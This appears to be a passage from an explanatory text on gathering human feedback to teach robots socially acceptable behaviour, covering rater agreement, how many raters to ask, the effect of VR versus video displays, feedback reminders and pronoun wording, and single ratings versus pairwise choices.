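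Georgiou and colleagues found that each person's scores were fairly consistent, so a check for careless raters would have revealed little wrong. They used each person's standard to generate scores for more examples and trained a separate model on each set. Some models learned the game significantly better than others. How well a model learned didn't depend significantly on whether the person knew the game or machine learning, so hiring technically experienced raters may not help. They did not test whether this holds for judgements of manners, where people may not share a goal.

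### How many people to ask

More raters help when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of correctly saying whether a robot interrupted a conversation. With three raters, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78% of the time. With five raters, the majority is right 84% of the time.

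Adding raters helps less if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 20% of clips, the camera hides the people who are talking, so every rater gets those clips wrong. In the other 80%, each rater is right 87.5% of the time, so a single rater is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of three raters is then right only 77% of the time, and a vote of five 79%. Adding more raters can't raise accuracy above 80%, but a better camera position could.

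If each rater is right 70% of the time and all raters make the same mistakes, the majority is also right 70% of the time, however many people vote. Hiring more people from the same background could likewise fail to improve accuracy if they all misread a custom in the same way.

A majority vote can't settle a real disagreement about a norm. Suppose 60% of visitors think a robot may greet strangers first and 40% object. A vote among five randomly chosen visitors would favour greeting 68% of the time, and a vote among 101 about 98% of the time. More votes make it clearer which opinion is more common, but four in ten visitors would still object. Developers should keep the individual answers so that they can see the split, and might have the robot wait for people to speak first.

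For scores on a scale, a standard formula shows how the reliability of the average grows with the number of raters:

reliability of the average = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of raters and r is the correlation for a single rater. Tjomsland and colleagues' published averages fit this formula with 12 raters per scene rather than 15. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about eight raters for mopping and 79 for carrying drinks, so a fixed number of raters per scene can be too many for one question and far too few for another.

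### What raters see

Raters can judge only what the display shows them. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), 31 people watched pairs of robot paths and chose the better path in each pair. They watched in virtual reality and in two kinds of flat video, one from above and one through the eyes of a person standing nearby. Each participant saw the same 25 pairs in all three displays, in random order.

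Participants made the same choice in virtual reality and in the overhead video for 69.2% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 68.6% between virtual reality and the eye-level video, and 67.0% between the two videos.

Some or all of this apparently strong effect of the display could be ordinary inconsistency, because people also change their minds when they see the same thing twice. If somebody picks the path they prefer 81% of the time in every display, two of their choices between the same paths will agree 69% of the time (0.81² + 0.19²), even if the display has no effect. De Heuvel and colleagues didn't repeat any pairs in the same display, so they can't separate the display's effect from this inconsistency.

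When choices differed, people tended to prefer shorter, straighter paths on flat screens, and these sometimes passed closer to the person. The researchers reported this pattern without testing it statistically. They then trained a policy on the choices from each display and compared all three with a policy trained without human preferences:

| Source of the choices | Closest distance to the person | Path length | Time |
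|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 1.33 m | 4.9 m | 9.6 s |
| Overhead video | 1.20 m | 4.9 m | 9.7 s |
| Eye-level video | 1.28 m | 5.4 m | 11.0 s |
| No preferences | 1.25 m | 4.9 m | 9.8 s |

The robot trained on overhead video passed closer to people than the one trained without human feedback. The raters for FAPL's crowd robots watched clips of circles on a flat plane, so they may also have had trouble judging when a robot came too close. However, randomness in training could explain part of the 13-centimetre difference between the virtual reality and overhead policies.

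Participants felt more confident about their judgements in virtual reality, and most ranked it as the most useful display, but their choices may not have been more accurate. Nobody met a real robot on the same paths or rated the final policies, so the study can't show which display best predicts how people would feel near a real robot. Virtual reality is the most plausible candidate because it gives a better sense of distance.

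### When and how to ask

People who are busy with something else often forget to give feedback. *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026) describes an experiment in which 71 people played Space Invaders alongside Nao, the small humanoid used in the school study. They pressed one key to approve of the robot's play and another to disapprove, while controlling their own spaceship.

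In the third and fourth of six games, the robot began to cross to the player's side of the screen to help. It reminded half the players to give feedback just before it first crossed, and the other half just afterwards. Players pressed a key about 3.7 times in the ten seconds after an early reminder. The players who hadn't yet been reminded pressed about 1.1 times in the ten seconds from the same point in the game, and twice in the ten seconds after their late reminder.

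An early reminder is useful because it draws attention to a behaviour that developers want people to judge. But the timing of the reminder made no significant difference to how much feedback people gave over whole games, and people responded less to it in the fourth game than in the third. A robot that keeps asking will probably get less feedback each time, and may become a nuisance.

Candon also varied the wording. The robot spoke either about itself ("so I am a better player") or about the team ("so we are a better team"). This had no significant effect on the number of presses, but it did affect how people rated the robot on a scale from 1 to 7:

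| Statement | Robot said "I" | Robot said "we" |
|---|---|---|
| I liked the robot's behaviour in the game | 5.47 | 5.96 |
| The robot was proficient | 6.35 | 6.77 |
| The robot was annoying | 2.40 | 1.82 |

The robot followed the same playing strategies in both conditions, yet people considered it more proficient when it said "we". A team that changed a robot's wording and movements at the same time could therefore mistake the effect of a pronoun for better movement.

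Personality also affected the amount of feedback. The groups already differed in the first two games, before the robot reminded anyone. Candon traced this partly to differences in agreeableness and expressiveness, and adjusted the later comparisons for them. More agreeable people tended to press less often, so a robot that learns from every press will learn more from less agreeable users unless it gives each person equal weight.

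The experiment measured the amount of feedback people gave but not its quality. Across all six games, 83.5% of key presses were positive, a higher share than in the kitchen study. A reminder might have prompted players to press the approval key out of politeness.

Another way to avoid tiring people is to ask each of them for very little feedback. *On designing socially acceptable reward shaping* (2016) describes a system that asked many online workers to each reward an agent for only a few steps as it solved a transport puzzle. The agent learned nearly perfect policies, and the workers generally found this way of working acceptable. "Socially acceptable" in the title refers to the burden on the workers, not to the agent's behaviour.

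The method worked on a puzzle, where teachers can agree on what counts as progress. Social acceptability might be harder to judge from short excerpts. A rater who sees only three steps doesn't know how the robot usually behaves, so can't reward an improvement as the dog's trainers did. This could make the feedback more consistent, but the excerpt may also leave out the conversation the robot is about to interrupt.

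### Single ratings and choices between two

Single ratings and choices between two behaviours can lead to different conclusions even if every rater is consistent. Suppose the guest who ordered a drink and two bystanders each rate two routes from 1 to 5:

| Rater | Through the conversation | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| Guest | 5 | 2 |
| First bystander | 2 | 3 |
| Second bystander | 2 | 3 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.7 |

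The route through the conversation has the higher mean rating, but if the same people vote for the better route, the route around it wins by two votes to one. The mean reflects how strongly the guest feels, but it only makes sense if a 5 from the guest means the same as a 5 from a bystander. The vote would give the same result if the bystanders had objected far more strongly, because it ignores strength of feeling.

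The dog experiment shows that single ratings can also contradict a direct comparison. On average, workers scored the first step of the detour 28 points higher after a bad dog than after an "alright" one. The steps were identical, so anyone who compared them side by side, without seeing the earlier rounds, would have had to rate them equal. Comparisons remove this difference as long as both clips have the same history.

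The format can also change what people judge. Sparrow broke more rules when it learned from preferences alone, but the format may not be the only cause, because choosing a favourite reply and checking a reply against a rule are also different questions.

When raters choose between two options, strict and generous raters can give the same answer. If one person scores two clips 2 and 3 and another scores them 8 and 9, both prefer the second clip. Raters can still disagree because they value different things. In Set, a person who counts correct cards would prefer a selection with two correct cards and no matching features to one with no correct cards and three matching features, while a person who counts matching features would prefer the second selection.

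Single ratings can record finer differences if people have time to choose them carefully. Georgiou and colleagues' participants used about seven of the ten available scores on average, whereas many people who had two seconds to set a slider moved it straight to an end or the middle. The tasks also differed, so time may not be the only reason for this contrast.

Asking raters to choose between behaviours is often safer for training than asking them to rate each one, because choices depend less on how each person uses the scale. Developers also need single ratings to measure acceptability, because a robot can be rude even if raters prefer it in every comparison.
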